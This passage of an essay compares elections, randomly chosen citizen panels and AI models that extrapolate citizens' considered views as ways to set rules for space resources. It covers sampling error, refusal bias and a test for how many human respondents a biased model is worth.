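If the public is split nearly evenly, a random panel of 500 has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and about 95% of panels would be within 4.4 points of the public. The size of the public hardly matters, so 500 people can represent 5.8 billion adults about as precisely as they can represent a city of a million. This is accurate enough to identify the majority if the public would divide 60 to 40. If it would divide 52 to 48, about 19% of panels would have a majority on the wrong side.

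Discussion makes a panel somewhat less precise because people in the same small group influence one another. If the panel's 500 members meet in groups of ten, and opinions within a group end up correlated at 0.1, the panel is only as informative as about 260 independent people, and the standard error rises to 3.1 points.

Refusals can do much more damage. If a share a of those invited accept, the panel will on average be off by

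(1 − a) × (support among those who accept − support among those who refuse)

Suppose 10% of the people invited to join a random panel accept, and 60% of them would support the rule after studying it, compared with 45% of those who refuse. If everyone invited studied the rule, 46.5% would support it, but support on the panel would average 60%, an error of 13.5 points. Inviting more people at the same acceptance rate wouldn't reduce this error.

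### How many people a biased model is worth

A citizen model with data on everyone can avoid the problem of people refusing to take part, but it may consistently err in one direction. If it overstates support for a rule by 10 percentage points, its error is the same size as the standard error of a random sample of 25 people, so by this measure it is about as accurate as asking 25 people. To match a random panel of 500, its systematic error could be no more than 2.2 points.

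Modeling more people doesn't help. If b is the systematic error in points and n is the number of people modeled, the typical total error near an even split is

√(b² + 2,500/n)

With b at 10, modeling 1,000 randomly chosen people gives an error of 10.1 points, and modeling all 5.8 billion adults gives 10.0.

Very large surveys can also be unrepresentative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey of about 250,000 people was no more accurate than a random sample of 10, while a carefully run panel of about 1,000 gave good estimates.

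By the same arithmetic, the 31-point average error in the Korean survey test makes GPT-6-sol worth about three people. Other models may be worth many more, and *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to find out. In its illustration, 40% of real people would say yes to a question, but a model's simulated answers would be yes 60% of the time. After a handful of simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% and excludes 40%, so extra answers only make a wrong estimate look more precise.

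One method for estimating how many human respondents a model can stand in for starts with similar questions that people have already answered. Researchers increase the number of simulated answers until the margins of error miss the real figures too often. The largest number that still works, after an adjustment, is the estimate. Every company selling simulated surveys should probably have to publish it. But the method needs human answers to similar questions, so researchers can't yet apply it to the judgments people would reach about space resources after reflection.

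### What sample sizes leave out

Chance errors vary from panel to panel, so they don't keep favoring the same side. A biased model might favor the same side on every question, which would be worse for the losers than an occasional unrepresentative panel. But designers can correct for a bias they have measured. If tests show that a model always overstates support by 10 points, its estimates are still useful because designers can subtract the 10 points.

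The comparison also assumes that both methods measure the same thing. A panel that studies for three years measures what people think after three years. If support would be 52% then but 45% after ten years of study, adding members to the panel would not remove the seven-point difference. A good model might predict that later change, and this is probably extrapolation's best chance to be more accurate than a panel.

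Sample size also doesn't measure how well a system treats minorities. John, in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), makes the best case for extrapolation on this point. He wants a very capable AI to follow a process that responds to everything each person values and how much they value it. A 51% majority would not get everything, and even someone with very unusual values would have some place in the future. Space is large enough to make this practical. If 45% of people favored the trust, 30% equal shares and 25% first use, each rule could govern a proportional part of the resources.

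John describes an ideal, and the sample proposal is far from it because it picks a single winner. Today's models also tend to make people sound alike, so they would probably do worst with the unusual people he most wants to protect. Elected representatives could also negotiate a proportional division, without predicting anyone's verdict.

### The three methods side by side

The costs in this table are rough. They assume that a world election costs $5 per adult, that panel members earn $100,000 a year, and that a citizen model needs the kind of two-hour interview Park's group used.

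| | Elected representatives | Panel of 500 chosen by lot | AI extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it asks of citizens | A vote, and a rough sense of how things are going | Years of study from 500 people | Personal data from everyone, and time to check the result |
| Accuracy about considered views | Poor on unfamiliar questions | Usually within 4.4 points, plus any bias from refusals | Unknown for reflective verdicts |
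| Equality | One vote each, but money buys influence | Equal chance of selection, then very unequal power | One model each, but possibly unequal errors |
| Main route to capture | Campaign money and lobbying | Bribes, later jobs and control of the briefing | Control of the model, its data and its standard of knowledge |
| Accountability | Voters can remove representatives | Members can explain themselves, but voters can't remove them | Only if the law makes the operators answerable |
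| Correcting errors | A later election | A new panel, if the law allows one | A new run, which may repeat the error |
| Cost | About $29 billion | About $150 million in pay over three years | 11.6 billion hours of interviews, plus computing |
| Speed | Months | Months to years | Quick once the data exist |

AI extrapolation can take more of citizens' time than it first appears to. Interviewing every adult for two hours would take an eighth of the time needed for all of them to deliberate for two days. A system that relied on existing records would save that time, but it would have the least information about people who leave few records.

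### If the rule can be revised

If the rule for space resources lapses after 20 years unless representatives renew it, elections have the advantage. Voters don't need a theory of property to notice that a first-use rule has set off an arms race, and they can elect people who promise to end it. A mistaken choice would last 20 years, which is bad but survivable.

A panel would still be useful for preparing the options put to voters. Lafont and Urbinati object to lotteries, but they would let citizens call for a panel to select and amend ballot measures before everyone votes on them. The public would then be deciding between better options.

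A rule may be hard to revise in practice even when the law allows it. A later government could open up a trust, but it would struggle to get back an asteroid that a company had already mined and sold. The first rule should therefore grant licenses that expire instead of permanent ownership. Many of the world's adults also can't vote their governments out, so an agreement among governments wouldn't give everyone this protection.

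### If the rule is permanent

Elections lose their main advantage if the rule is permanent, and the sensible choice is usually to postpone adopting it. If delay is impossible, random panels look best, because some actual people would have studied the question and could explain their conclusion.

One panel isn't enough for a permanent decision. Suppose organizers run five independent panels and adopt the trust only if all five have a majority for it. If 52% of the public would support the trust after study, all five would approve it about 36% of the time, and all five would reject it about once in 4,500 attempts. Most of the time the panels would disagree and the trust would not be adopted, which seems right when the public is so evenly divided. The panels should have different briefings and organizers, because five panels that share a bias could all make the same mistake.

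A public vote should follow, perhaps requiring a two-thirds majority. Voters could reject a conclusion that the panels had failed to explain, so they wouldn't have to defer blindly in the sense Lafont objects to, even though the vote wouldn't make them well informed.

Extrapolation could still help as a warning, since even uncertain predictions can justify blocking a rule, as in Yudkowsky's cheesecake example. If several independently built systems predicted that a large minority would come to see a rule as a terrible wrong, that would be a good reason to delay it.

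### What would make extrapolation the best choice

Extrapolation would have to beat real, flawed panels, and an experiment could test whether it does. In one design, organizers invite 5,000 people to a three-year panel, and 500 accept. Before anyone begins to study, an AI system predicts what the people who refused would conclude. The organizers then pick 500 of the refusers at random for a second panel and offer enough money and help at home that nearly all agree to join. If the system's predictions were closer than the first panel's conclusions to what the second panel concluded, the system would represent the refusers better than the volunteers did.

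The system would have to repeat this on new subjects, with similar accuracy for different kinds of people. Outsiders would have to be able to reproduce its estimates, and most people who checked their own predicted verdicts would have to accept them as fair. Even then, a panel might be good enough and easier to trust. Extrapolation would be the best choice only where panels were much less accurate, too slow, or unable to handle the number of questions. Those conditions fit thousands of minor, reversible decisions a year better than one permanent rule, and the minor decisions would also provide regular evidence of whether the system worked.

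Elections and random panels, like AI extrapolation, don't require everyone to study every issue, so evidence that people have limited knowledge and time doesn't by itself favor extrapolation.
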